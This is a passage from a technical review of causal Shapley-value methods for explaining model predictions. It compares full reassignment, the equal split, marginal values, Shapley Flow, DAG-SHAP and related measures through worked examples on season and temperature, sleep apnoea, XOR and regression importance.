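Symmetric causal Shapley values, which split the indirect effect equally, include orderings in which temperature enters before season. On a day at −5 degrees, the causal value function then averages over random dates, including July days at −5 degrees, which the model never saw in training. Jullum and colleagues object to marginal Shapley values because a model's output for such implausible combinations has little practical relevance. Their objection also applies to symmetric causal values, although to fewer coalitions. When causes enter first, the season is always in place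 before the temperature, and the value function draws a missing temperature from days in that season.

### One contribution, term by term

The division of each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect takes a simple form in a linear model. Let S be the features already set, i the next feature and R the rest. The whole contribution then reduces to differences between averages:

φᵢ(π) = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ | do(x_S)]) + Σ βₖ(E[Xₖ | do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[Xₖ | do(x_S)]), summed over all k in R.

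The first term is the direct effect, which compares the feature's value with its expected value after the earlier interventions. The sum is the indirect effect. For each feature still missing, it multiplies the shift that xᵢ causes in that feature's average by that feature's coefficient.

With two features, the analyst therefore needs only two facts about the world: the average of X₂ after someone sets X₁, and the average of X₁ after someone sets X₂. The analyst cannot learn either average from a correlation between the features.

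### Four causes of the same correlation

Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures that produce the same observed data. In all four, both features have mean 0 and E[X₂ | x₁] = αx₁. The model is f = βx₂, which does not use X₁.

In the *chain*, X₁ causes X₂, as season causes temperature. In the *fork*, X₂ causes X₁. For this structure, Heskes and colleagues suggest a model of hotel occupancy that uses season (X₂) and ignores temperature (X₁). For the other two structures, they use a model that predicts hours of sleep, with obesity as X₁ and sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep, as X₂. In the *confounder* structure, a hidden factor such as a genetic predisposition causes both conditions. In the *cycle*, each condition makes the other worse.

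Every method divides credit in one of three ways. In an invented example, the model subtracts 3 minutes of sleep for each interruption per hour. One person has 6 more interruptions per hour than average, while people of the same body weight typically have 8 more than average. The model therefore predicts 18 minutes less sleep than average for this person.

| Pattern | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ | Body weight, in minutes | Apnoea, in minutes |
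|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | βx₂ | 0 | −18 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | −12 | −6 |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | −24 | +6 |

Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, lists the pattern for each combination of method and structure:

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | direct | direct | direct | direct |
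| Conditional, all orderings | split | split | split | split |
| Conditional, causes first | root cause | direct | split | split |
| Causal, all orderings | split | direct | direct | split |
| Causal, causes first | root cause | direct | direct | split |

Marginal values and symmetric conditional values give the same answer in every column, since neither uses causal knowledge. Asymmetric conditional values do, but they give the wrong answer under confounding. A high body weight is then evidence of the genetic predisposition, which makes apnoea more likely, so the expected number of interruptions rises by 8 once the weight is known. The conditional value function therefore attributes 12 minutes of lost sleep to body weight, even though losing weight would not change the person's genes or apnoea. Putting causes first does not help, because neither feature causes the other and both orderings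 are still allowed. The causal value function attributes nothing to body weight, because setting the weight leaves the expected apnoea at its average.

Heskes and colleagues assume that the cycle has settled into an equilibrium in which setting one feature shifts the other by as much as observing it would. Not every feedback loop behaves like this. Suppose apnoea equals b times body weight plus other influences, and body weight equals a times apnoea plus other influences. Setting the weight changes the expected apnoea only through b, whereas observing a high weight also suggests that some other influence caused apnoea, which then raised the weight.

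The two causal versions agree in the fork, the confounder and the cycle, so these structures support the causal value function but give no reason to prefer equal weights. Only the chain can give one, and there Heskes and colleagues say that the better explanation may depend on the context. Equal weights combine a context in which someone sets the season first with one in which someone sets the temperature first. According to one psychological theory, people also judge causes by considering several scenarios. A test with the logical function XOR suggests that equal weights are also less sensitive to mistakes in the assumed causal structure. Heskes and colleagues concede that full reassignment may be preferable when the causal relations follow from a clear temporal order.

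### What the analyst has to supply

Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial causal ordering, which puts groups of features in order. The analyst also judges whether the features in each group share a hidden common cause or influence each other. The ordering and these judgements together define a *causal chain graph*, which has arrows between groups and undirected lines within them.

A theorem then expresses the effect of any intervention in terms of distributions that one can estimate from ordinary data. P(X_R | do(x_S)) is a product with one factor for each group τ:

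- P(missing members of τ | all earlier groups), if the members share a hidden cause,
- P(missing members of τ | all earlier groups, known members of τ), if the members influence each other.

The proof applies the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus. An intervention on a later group cannot affect an earlier one, so it can be ignored. An intervention on an earlier group has the same effect as observing it. Within a group, an intervention can be ignored if the correlation comes from a hidden cause, and it can be treated as an observation if the members influence each other.

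To calculate v(S), the analyst draws the missing features group by group, in causal order. For example, if the coalition contains only a temperature of 13 degrees and the weather features influence each other, the analyst first draws the date from the whole data set, then draws humidity and wind speed from their distribution given that date and temperature.

The paper's pseudocode departs from the theorem by drawing the missing members of a confounded group independently of each other, although their hidden common cause keeps them correlated. This doesn't change the averages of a linear model, but it can matter if the model contains interactions.

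The theorem gives the marginal value function if all features form a single group with a hidden common cause, and the conditional value function if they form a single group whose members influence one another. Anyone who uses either of these older value functions to describe causes in the world is therefore making the corresponding causal assumption, whether or not they have thought about it.

The theorem also explains why the causal and conditional versions of full reassignment coincide in an unconfounded chain. When causes are set before their effects, a missing feature never comes before one that is already set. Missing values are therefore filled in only from causes to effects, and in that direction observing and setting have the same consequences. The two versions can differ only when part of a confounded group is set and the rest is missing.

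Jullum and colleagues have added both methods to the shapr package. The user specifies the causal order, marks each group as confounded or not, and chooses between all orderings and causes-first orderings. For seven features in groups of one, two and four, causes-first orderings include only 20 of the 128 possible coalitions, while weighting all orderings equally requires all 128.

The causal value function works only with the estimation methods in shapr that draw samples, whereas asymmetric conditional values work with all of them. Heskes and colleagues say that causal values add no computational complexity to conditional ones, but Jullum and colleagues point out that drawing one group after another requires many more calls to the sampling method, which can take a long time with the slower methods. CauSHAPley, the earlier package by Heskes and colleagues, supports only a Gaussian distribution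 of the features.

### The bike rentals of October and December

For the bike rental experiment, Heskes and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days in 2011 and 2012. One feature counts the days since January 2011. Two more represent the season as the cosine and sine of the time of year. The cosine variable runs from −1 on January 1 to +1 on July 1. The remaining features are temperature, feels-like temperature, wind speed and humidity.

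Heskes and colleagues put the day count first in the causal order, followed by the two season variables and then the weather. They treated the season variables as confounded and the weather variables as influencing each other. On the test days, marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Symmetric causal values gave season much more of the credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter.

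Heskes and colleagues then compared two days of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. (Bucur dates the October day October 9 instead of October 10.) Marginal values, which hardly distinguish the two days, credited almost everything to temperature. Full reassignment heavily emphasized the cosine variable. The equal split gave substantial credit to both season and temperature, and its explanations differed between the two days. They consider the equal split the most natural of the three.

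An intermediate result is to be expected, though, because in a linear model with one cause and one mediator, the equal split lies exactly halfway between marginal values and full reassignment, whatever the data. The experiment therefore illustrates the method but hardly tests it. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) notes that some reviewers found the experiment very sketchy, and it asks for complex cases in which crediting only the root cause is not preferable. The bike data do not really provide such a case, because the causal order from date to weather is unusually clear. The paper concedes that full reassignment may be the better choice here.

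Season's large credit under full reassignment also depends on an approximation. The day count determines the date, which determines the season. Since the day count comes first in the causal order, full reassignment should give it all the credit for the season and leave the season variables with none, just as a column for the Earth's position would take season's credit in the midwinter example. This did not happen, because Heskes and colleagues approximated the features with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which captures only linear relations. Over two full years, the cosine variable rises and falls twice while the day count increases steadily, so their linear correlation is close to zero. With the exact distribution, the equal split would also have moved some of season's credit to the day count.

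The same approximation probably explains why the causal and conditional versions of full reassignment were almost identical. They could differ only through the season variables, the one confounded group. The sine and cosine of the year are uncorrelated over whole years, and a Gaussian distribution treats uncorrelated features as independent.

Jullum and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same causal order, again with a Gaussian distribution. Under full reassignment, the cosine variable often received large values and temperature received values near zero. The two symmetric versions in their comparison, conditional and marginal, gave more credit to temperature. These results agree with the original ones, but the comparison did not include symmetric causal values, so it does not test the explanation that Heskes and colleagues prefer.

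### An argument from axioms

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the properties that a measure of causal contribution should have. The paper is mainly about outcomes in the world. In its example, a video streaming company wants to know how much discounts, advertising, reported bugs and six other factors contribute to keeping its customers. A model's prediction is the special case in which a known function produces the outcome Y.

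They propose four axioms:

- *Perfect assignment*: the contributions add up to the expected outcome when every feature is set to its value, measured from the average outcome.
- *Causal irrelevance*: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else is set.
- *Causal symmetry*: two features get equal contributions if setting one always has the same effect on the outcome as setting the other.
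- *Causal approximation*: for any set of features, the sum of their contributions is close to E[Y | do(those features)], in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

Only one measure satisfies all four. Jung and colleagues call it the *do-Shapley value*, and its formula is that of symmetric causal Shapley values.

They emphasise that the axioms do not fix a value function in advance, whereas Shapley's original axioms apply to one already chosen. But the fourth axiom comes close to choosing one, because it specifies the expected outcome under intervention as the quantity to approximate. Causal irrelevance is a more independent argument against conditional values. If a hidden factor causes both obesity and apnoea, setting body weight never changes predicted sleep, yet conditional values attribute 12 lost minutes to body weight.

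The argument for equal weights depends on the causal symmetry axiom. If season determines day length exactly and the model uses only day length, setting either feature has the same effect on the prediction, so the axiom requires equal shares. Someone who agrees with Frye and colleagues about such pairs will reject the axiom, and so will not be persuaded by the uniqueness theorem, which assumes it.

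Do-Shapley values also require more knowledge when the outcome is not a model's prediction. The company cannot calculate how its customers would respond to an arbitrary combination of discounts and bugs, so it must infer the effect of every coalition from past data. Nine factors have 512 coalitions, and full reassignment with a complete causal order would use only ten of them. Jung and colleagues prove that the effects of all coalitions can be inferred if no factor is linked to one of its direct effects through hidden common causes, and a computer can check this condition quickly.

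They also let the analyst restrict the attribution to some of the features. An arrow then replaces any causal path through an omitted feature. In the chain from season through day length to temperature, omitting day length would give season back the half of the indirect effect that had been credited to day length. The axioms don't determine which features to omit, so the analyst still has to decide.

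### Averaging over orderings in regression

Statisticians averaged over orderings long before anyone explained machine-learning models this way. They wanted to divide R², the proportion of an outcome's variance that a linear regression explains, among correlated input variables. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the variables one at a time and averaging each variable's increase in R² over all orderings. The method, now called LMG after their initials, is a Shapley value, as later authors noticed.

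In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) defended LMG against a rival method that assigns a share of zero to any variable with a coefficient of zero. She described a causal structure in which X₁ influences the outcome only through two other variables. When the regression includes both of them, the coefficient of X₁ is zero. Grömping saw no reason why its share should also be zero, since X₁ still influences the outcome indirectly.

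This defends giving an indirect cause some credit, but Grömping did not claim that averaging is the right way to treat a known chain. She pointed out that the same regression equation fits a second structure, in which X₁ and one of the other variables swap roles, and a share of zero for X₁ seemed far more reasonable to her there. Like symmetric conditional Shapley values, LMG uses only observed correlations, so it cannot distinguish the two structures.

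With two variables and β₁ = 0, her formula gives X₁ a share of ρ²/2 of the explained variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two variables. In the season example, α = 10 and γ = 0.05 imply ρ² = 0.5, so season would receive a quarter of the explained variance and temperature three quarters. These shares would not change if temperature caused the season. Putting season first in the ordering would give each variable half.

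Grömping described LMG's tendency to even out the shares of correlated variables as a precaution against uncertainty about the underlying structure. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) likewise recommends LMG for explanation because it is compatible with any causal structure among the variables, and so allows for uncertainty about the model. This is a reason to average when nobody knows the causal direction, but not to divide the credit equally when everyone agrees that season affects temperature.

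In her later review, *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping rejects shares that depend on a single ordering, except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order. She adds that all of these measures, including LMG, are too coarse for researchers who can work with a detailed causal model.

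## The case for leaving the credit with the mediator, or for crediting links instead of features

Full reassignment and the equal split both explain a model using facts about the world, such as the dependence of temperature on season. Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of an algorithm should not use such facts. The algorithm computes a number from a list of numbers, and why January is cold does not affect that computation.

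### Changing one input and nothing else

Their distinction between the features in the world and the model's inputs leads to the marginal value function, because overwriting the temperature input leaves the season input unchanged. The argument requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any model, so nobody has to find out whether obesity causes sleep apnoea or the other way round. On the mild midwinter day, season receives zero and temperature the whole −320, regardless of how season and temperature are causally related.

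These numbers are useful for tracing a strange prediction to a bad entry. If a clerk mistypes the temperature, the season column doesn't change, so an engineer looking for the error needs to know how the output responds to each entry by itself. Janzing and colleagues begin their paper with image classifiers that fail after changes too small for people to notice. Such an attack changes the inputs but not the object in front of the camera.

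They also want a feature that the model ignores to receive zero credit, a requirement they call sensitivity. The null player axiom does not guarantee this, because it applies to the value function rather than the model. An ignored feature can still change the conditional or causal value function and so receive credit, as in their example of two features that are always equal. Of the three value functions, only the marginal one always satisfies sensitivity.

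Their experiments add little to this argument. In one, they repeatedly drew four of the 561 features in a data set of smartphone movements and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct attribution for a feature with coefficient αⱼ, and marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. But this expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so only estimation error could have produced a different result. Anyone who thinks that season deserves credit would reject this expression as the correct attribution.

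Marginal values can also differ between two models that always make the same predictions in practice. Suppose one model uses the air temperature and the other uses the reading of a perfectly accurate thermometer. For each model, the marginal values on the midwinter day assign the whole −320 to the column it uses and zero to the other. This would be useful to an engineer deciding which sensor to maintain, but it would probably baffle someone who wants to know what about the day lowered the forecast.

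### The zero for season

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) adapt an example from Pearl in which the season influences the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery using only the sprinkler and the wetness, so marginal Shapley values give season zero credit. They object that this may mislead a user, because a change of season would certainly affect the prediction.

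They show a milder case with health data on 9,932 people. A model with 100 decision trees predicts survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements. For a person aged 40, compared with a reference person aged 35, marginal values credit age with an increase of 0.10 in the model's risk score. Causes-first values credit it with 0.16, because age also acts through blood pressure. (Conditional values give −0.26, as if age were protective. The expected age of people with this person's magnesium level is above 40, so when magnesium enters first, learning the actual age lowers the predicted risk.)

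The two sides could agree on a definition of causal relevance and still disagree about whether season meets it. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally relevant if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome. With the model's prediction as the outcome, season is relevant if "setting the season" means changing the season in the world, because the temperature changes too, but irrelevant if it means overwriting a number in a spreadsheet. Janzing and colleagues ask how the prediction would change if someone edited an input, while Wang and colleagues ask how it would change if the world were different and the inputs changed accordingly.

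### How Shapley Flow credits links

Wang and colleagues give credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to features such as season, and they include the model's output in the graph as its last node. Each arrow, or link, sends the current value of one node to the next. Removing a link leaves the receiving node with the sender's old value.

The method compares the input to be explained with a background input. For the midwinter example, let the background be an average day, with every variable at 0, and use the version of the model that also responds directly to season, so that the prediction is −420. Temperature depends on season and on other weather influences. These contribute +6 degrees, since the day was 4 degrees colder than average although midwinter days are usually 10 degrees colder. One pass through the graph looks like this:

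1. Season sends its new value to the model, and the prediction falls by 100. The link from season to the prediction receives −100.
2. Season sends its new value to temperature, which falls to −10 and immediately passes this on to the model. The prediction falls by another 800. Both links on this route, season to temperature and temperature to prediction, receive −800.
3. The other weather influences raise the temperature from −10 to −4, which again passes straight on to the model. The prediction rises by 480. Both links on this route receive +480.

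The order of the steps can vary, but each change must travel all the way to the output before another one starts. Shapley Flow averages the credits over all such orders. In a linear model they all give the same result:

| Link | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → prediction | −100 |
| Season → temperature | −800 |
| Other weather → temperature | +480 |
| Temperature → prediction | −320 |

Credit behaves like water in pipes. The links into temperature carry −800 and +480, and the link out of it carries their sum, −320.

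The analyst gets a number for each feature by drawing a *boundary* through the graph, with the causes on one side and the output on the other, and adding up the credit on each feature's links that cross it. Everything beyond the boundary counts as "the model". If the boundary is just before the actual model, season gets −100 and temperature −320, which are the marginal values. If it is just after the original causes, season gets −900 and the other weather influences get +480, which also total −420. These are the values of full reassignment, except that the +480 is no longer attributed to temperature but, more accurately, to the other weather influences.

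So Janzing and Frye would draw the boundary in different places, and both get correct numbers from the same graph. No boundary in this graph produces the equal split, which gives −500 to season and +80 to temperature.

One can also add up all the links that leave a feature, regardless of boundaries. Season then has −900 and temperature −320, and their sum misses the prediction by −800 because it counts the indirect effect twice, once for season and once for temperature. Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow therefore violates efficiency, which is true if one reads the values as shares of a single total. Wang and colleagues require only that the links across any one boundary add up to the prediction, so a bar chart that mixes several boundaries would count some effects twice.

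### Copies and conservation

The conservation rule follows from the axioms. Wang and colleagues require efficiency at every boundary, linearity, and zero credit for a link that never changes the output. They also require *boundary consistency*, which means a link must get the same credit at every boundary that crosses it. Without this axiom, describing the later steps in more detail could change the credit of the early causes. They prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies all four axioms.

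Crediting links avoids the problem that copies cause for the equal split. If someone records day length as a step between season and temperature, the links from season to day length and from day length to temperature each carry −800, and all other credits stay the same. A column for the Earth's orbit, which would take all of season's credit under full reassignment, only adds a link into season that carries −900. The links out of season keep their credit.

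Wang and colleagues also measured how well several methods recover direct and indirect effects in linear models. The paper defines an indirect effect as the whole change in output after an intervention on a feature. In random graphs with ten nodes, marginal values had no error for direct effects and a mean error of 1.1 for indirect effects. Causes-first values had mean errors of 1.2 for direct effects and 1.1 for indirect effects, and Shapley Flow had no error for either. The test favors Shapley Flow because it keeps several numbers for each feature and can match both effects, whereas a method with one number per feature must get at least one wrong whenever they differ. The comparison did not include symmetric causal values.

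Crediting links requires a complete causal graph and an estimate of how each variable responds to its causes. For the health data, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for every node and gave each one a noise term for unrecorded influences. They call their graph an oversimplification, but it still had so many links that they displayed only the ten with the most credit.

### When direct and indirect effects are both zero

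In a linear model one could also obtain the credit of each route by multiplying coefficients, as geneticists and sociologists did long before Shapley values came into use. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, show why this does not work in general. Let X₂ be a copy of X₁, and let the outcome be their product:

X₂ = X₁,

Y = X₁X₂.

When X₁ goes from 0 to 1, so does Y. The effect can reach Y directly or through X₂, and we want to know how much of the change in Y comes through each path.

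*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which Pearl first published in 2001, gives the standard definitions. The *natural direct effect* is the change in Y when X₁ takes its new value but the mediator keeps its old one, which here is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The *natural indirect effect* is the change in Y when X₁ keeps its old value but the mediator takes the value it would have after the change in X₁, which is 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0. The total effect is 1, and neither definition accounts for any of it, because each changes only one factor of the product and leaves the other at 0.

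The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if we measure one of them in reverse, from 1 back to 0, and subtract it. With X₁ held at 1, the reversed indirect effect is 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Subtracting this from the natural direct effect of 0 gives the correct total of 1, and the mediator's channel gets all of it. If we reverse the direct effect instead, the direct channel gets everything. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), which explains why an outcome differs between two populations, describes both decompositions and suggests either averaging over them or following an order that respects the causal graph.

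Singal and Michailidis choose to average. Their *recursive Shapley value* starts with the source, which receives the total effect of 1, and then holds a small game at each node in which the outgoing links are the players. The worth of a set of links is the credit the node would have received if only those links had passed on the change. At X₁ the game is

v(neither link) = 0,

v(direct link) = 0,

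v(link to X₂) = 0,

v(both links) = 1.

The Shapley value of this game is ½ for each link. X₂ then passes its ½ on to Y, so the two channels together carry the whole effect. Shapley Flow gives the same halves, because the entire change occurs when the second channel opens. In linear models, the recursive method gives the same result as the older method of multiplying coefficients.

The causal shares for features differ from the shares for links. If X₁ enters first, X₂ changes with it, and the causal value rises from 0 to 1. If X₂ enters first, the product stays at 0 until X₁ arrives. X₁ therefore receives 1 and X₂ receives 0 in both orderings, so the equal split and full reassignment agree. The equal split still divides X₁'s effect into direct and indirect parts. Under Heskes's decomposition, the effect is all indirect in the first ordering and all direct in the second, which again gives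 ½ each. Marginal values, by contrast, give ½ to each feature, which matches the shares of the two links that enter Y.

### Interventions on edges

Sun and colleagues also start from links, but they want one number per feature, and they want those numbers to add up. An *edge intervention* fixes the value that one node sends to another and leaves the node's other outgoing links alone. For example, it can set the season the model receives to winter without changing the temperature. Their method, DAG-SHAP, adds the links one at a time, always adding the links into a node before the links out of it, and averages over all permitted orders. Each feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing links.

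In a linear chain, the cause gets the whole indirect effect. Fixing the link from season to temperature changes the expected temperature to −10, which contributes −800. Fixing the link from temperature to the prediction then changes the temperature from −10 to the actual −4, which contributes +480. Unlike Shapley Flow, DAG-SHAP credits this second link with only the part of the effect that season has not already explained.

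The paper's example also doesn't distinguish DAG-SHAP from full reassignment. X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus an independent draw from the same distribution, and Y is the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2), DAG-SHAP gives the cause 3/2 and the mediator 1/2, whereas symmetric causal values give them 3/4 and 5/4. Sun and colleagues consider the symmetric result misleading because the cause should receive more. But full reassignment, which puts the cause first, gives the same 3/2 and 1/2 as DAG-SHAP. The cause's larger share also depends on a baseline of 0 for Y. With Y's average of 1 as the baseline, DAG-SHAP would give each feature 1/2.

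The methods give different results when features interact. Take the product Y = X₁X₂ again, and suppose the mediator X₂ rises by 1 independently, in addition to following X₁. Both variables start at 0, X₁ ends at 1 and X₂ at 2, so Y rises to 2. Full reassignment gives 1 to each feature. DAG-SHAP gives 4/3 to the cause and 2/3 to the mediator, because the cause's direct link can also enter last and be credited with the full value of the combination. Sun and colleagues call this property *externality*. In full reassignment the mediator always enters after the cause, so the mediator's own contribution can never add to the cause's credit.

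However, the rule for ordering the links can shift credit from one link to another. In the original product example, where X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, DAG-SHAP gives 2/3 to the direct link and 1/3 to the link from X₁ to X₂. The link from X₂ to Y receives nothing, but it must come after the link from X₁ to X₂. The link from X₁ to X₂ therefore tends to come earlier in the ordering, where it contributes less. The genes in the tumour study gained an advantage over the confounders in a similar way.

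### Weights from estimated causal strength

*Causal SHAP* keeps credit with features but adjusts it according to how strongly each feature seems to influence the outcome. An algorithm called PC first proposes a causal graph by testing which features are statistically independent. IDA then estimates the strength of each link by regression. The total effect Wᵢ of a feature is the sum over all its routes to the outcome, where each route counts as the product of its links. Finally, the method multiplies the symmetric causal value of each feature by

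γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|

and rescales all the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

The mediator's share of the indirect effect now depends on these weights. In the original midwinter example, the equal split gives season −400 and temperature +80. Suppose the estimated effects match the model, so one unit of season adds 800 rentals and one degree adds 80. The weights are then 10/11 for season and 1/11 for temperature, and after rescaling, season gets about −327 and temperature about +7.

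These numbers depend on the units, unless the analyst standardises the features first. If someone records season from −100 to +100 instead of −1 to +1, one unit of season is worth only 8 rentals, and the weights swap places. The weighted values become −36 and +73, whose sum is positive although the prediction is below average. Rescaling therefore reverses both signs, so season gets +320 and temperature gets −640. Midwinter would then appear to increase rentals, even though the day and the model are the same.

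The method also gives zero credit to any feature that has no causal path to the outcome in the estimated graph, even if the model relies on it. Janzing and colleagues wanted the reverse. A doctor looking for causes of a disease may prefer this method, but it would hide a model's use of a misleading correlate from an engineer trying to detect it.

### Responsibility for an actual outcome

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure, *probabilistic causal impact* (PCI), that does not divide a fixed total. It takes how much the outcome would change if a candidate cause had been different, and subtracts how much the outcome would still vary if the cause kept its actual value and the random factors were redrawn. They compare PCI with Shapley values in the chain X → M → Y. X has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance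 of 0.1. The best prediction of Y is M.

When all three variables equal 1, the prediction exceeds its average by 0.5. Both conditional and symmetric causal Shapley values give X and M 0.25 each. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that Shapley averaging cannot distinguish a direct cause from an indirect one. But the shares are equal because, in this case, M equals its expected value given X. If M were 1.2, the symmetric causal values would be 0.25 for X and 0.45 for M. Even in the original case, full reassignment gives all 0.5 to X and marginal values give all 0.5 to M, so these methods do distinguish the two roles.

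PCI gives 0.249 to X and 0.283 to M. Both receive credit for the same influence, and M receives a little more because less noise lies between it and the outcome. Urbaniak and colleagues treat the direction of this ranking as a convention and say that a method favouring the more distant cause would be equally principled. The scores do not have to add up to a particular total. When every variable is at its mean, all the Shapley values are zero because there is no deviation to divide, but PCI still gives 0.154 to X and 0.189 to M.

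PCI can also hold other variables, called *witnesses*, at their actual values. If M can be a witness for X, and X for M, then X scores 0.186 and M scores 0.319. X loses credit because changing it has no effect while M stays fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues regard this comparison as only an illustration because the two scores use different witnesses.

Another of their examples gives a reason to be cautious about the equal split. A bank rejects people who fail a credit check, and only people with bad credit can fail it. Bob failed. If "failed the check" is one of the features, some orderings set it to "yes" before they set Bob's credit, so the causal value function must average over applicants with good credit who failed the check. The model has no prediction for such people, so Bob's symmetric causal values are undefined. Causes-first orderings avoid the problem because they always set his credit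 before the result of the check.

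## Weak links, interactions and wrong causal graphs

In the linear chain, full reassignment and the equal split differ by half of the indirect effect, so the choice between them hardly matters when the link from cause to mediator is weak, and they agree when there is no link. This no longer holds when the two features interact in the model.

### A link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues use XOR, a function of two binary features that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In their data, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability (1 + ε)/4, and the other two pairs each have probability (1 − ε)/4. Each feature is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ε measures the strength of the link between them, from independent at ε = 0 to always equal at ε = 1.

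Suppose X₁ causes X₂ and the model has learned XOR perfectly. For the input (0, 0), the causal value function gives

v(∅) = ½(1 − ε),

v({1}) = ½(1 − ε),

v({2}) = ½,

v({1, 2}) = 0.

The average prediction is the probability that the features differ. Setting X₁ to 0 leaves this probability unchanged, because X₂ still follows X₁ as closely as before. Setting X₂ to 0 cuts the link, so X₁ is then a fair coin and the expected prediction is ½. The attributions are

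| Method | Cause X₁ | Mediator X₂ | Both at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reassignment | 0 | ε/2 − ½ | 0, −½ |
| Equal split | −¼ | ε/2 − ¼ | −¼, −¼ |
| Marginal values | ε/4 − ¼ | ε/4 − ¼ | −¼, −¼ |

Let ε = 0 and suppose the analyst has drawn no arrow between the features. Every method then averages over both orderings and gives each feature −¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂, the equal split stays the same, but full reassignment jumps to 0 for X₁ and −½ for X₂. Reversing the arrow swaps these two values, so the direction of a link that does not exist determines which feature gets all the credit. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump when they trained neural networks on samples of 100 data points, with 100 runs for each value of ε.

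The jump occurs because the permitted orderings depend on which arrows the graph contains, however weak they are. By contrast, the causal value function uses the graph only through the distributions that result from interventions, and a weak link changes these only slightly, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* points out. The paper finds a similar jump in a measure of information flow that holds a feature's direct causes fixed. For XOR with independent fair coins, deleting the arrow between the coins reduces this measure from one bit to zero.

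An analyst can avoid the jump by ordering the features by time, whether or not arrows connect them, but then the coin that lands second gets all the credit.

The equal split has a problem at the other extreme, ε = 1, where X₂ always equals X₁, so the prediction is always 0 and there is nothing to explain. Full reassignment gives both features zero, but the equal split gives the cause −¼ and the mediator +¼, because the ordering that sets X₂ first averages over the pair (1, 0), which never occurs. The XOR test therefore supports the equal split only when the link is weak, which is all that Heskes and colleagues claim.

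Heskes and colleagues also tried a medical data set whose features depend on each other only weakly. A neural network with five hidden units used seven features to distinguish healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. One feature was the number of copies of the gene variant APOE4, a known risk factor for abnormal levels of the protein amyloid beta. The equal split gave nearly the same explanations as marginal values, whereas full reassignment put more emphasis on APOE4. So the equal split did not fall halfway between the other two, although it does in the linear chain. The reason could be interactions, or longer causal routes, since two more features follow amyloid beta in the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

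### Shared information and interaction

The XOR example has no indirect effect at ε = 0, but full reassignment still moves credit, because the orderings also determine which variable gets credit for an interaction.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, describe this in terms of variance. They could not simply average the attributions over a data set, because conditional Shapley values average to zero. Instead, they measured how much of the variance of a target T each feature explains. Let L(X₁) be the variance that X₁ explains alone, and L(X₁, X₂) the variance that both explain together. Their interaction term is

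W = L(X₁, X₂) − L(X₁) − L(X₂).

If X₁ enters first, it gets L(X₁), and X₂ gets L(X₂) + W. When the features carry the same information, as with season and day length, W is negative and the later feature loses credit. Full reassignment is meant for this case. When the features are informative only in combination, W is positive, and the later feature gets more credit than it would as the only feature in the model. A causes-first ordering can then favour the mediator.

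Kelen and colleagues give an example with two independent features that follow a standard normal distribution:

T = (2X₁ + 2X₂)² = 4X₁² + 8X₁X₂ + 4X₂².

The two squared terms each have a variance of 32, and the product term has a variance of 64. The first feature to enter explains only its own square, so it is credited with 32. The second is credited with both its own square and the product, for a total of 96. Weighting the two orderings equally would give each feature 64. If T is just X₁X₂, the later feature gets all the credit.

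When features are independent, an analyst has no causal reason to put either one first, so Kelen and colleagues add a version in which X₁ does cause X₂. The mediator is X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where Y is independent noise, and the target is T = (X₁ + X₂)². The cause again gets 32 and the mediator 96, which they call incorrect. But the ordering is not the reason for the cause's smaller share. The mediator alone would explain 103.68 of the total of 128, because it also carries much of the information in X₁. Averaging the conditional version over both orderings would give the cause 28.16 and the mediator 99.84, so the cause gets slightly more under full reassignment. W is −7.68 in this example because the shared information outweighs the interaction.

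A clearer case comes from data on 2,215 American communities, used to predict the rate of violent crime. The percentage of residents aged 12 to 29 reduces the variance by 7.58%, and the percentage of men who have never married reduces it by 9.22%. Together they reduce it by 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate reductions, even though their correlation of 0.79 suggests that they share much of their information. If age enters first, marriage gets 15.12%, far more than it explains alone. If marriage enters first, age gets 13.48%.

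Kelen and colleagues found positive interaction terms in a large share of the 7,626 possible pairs of features in this data set. Some of these terms may be noise. They kept only a tenth of the data for testing, about 220 communities, and attribute some of the positive terms to the small sample.

### Restricting the model to a sum

They propose to combine full reassignment with a *generalized additive model*, which predicts the target by adding up a separate function of each feature:

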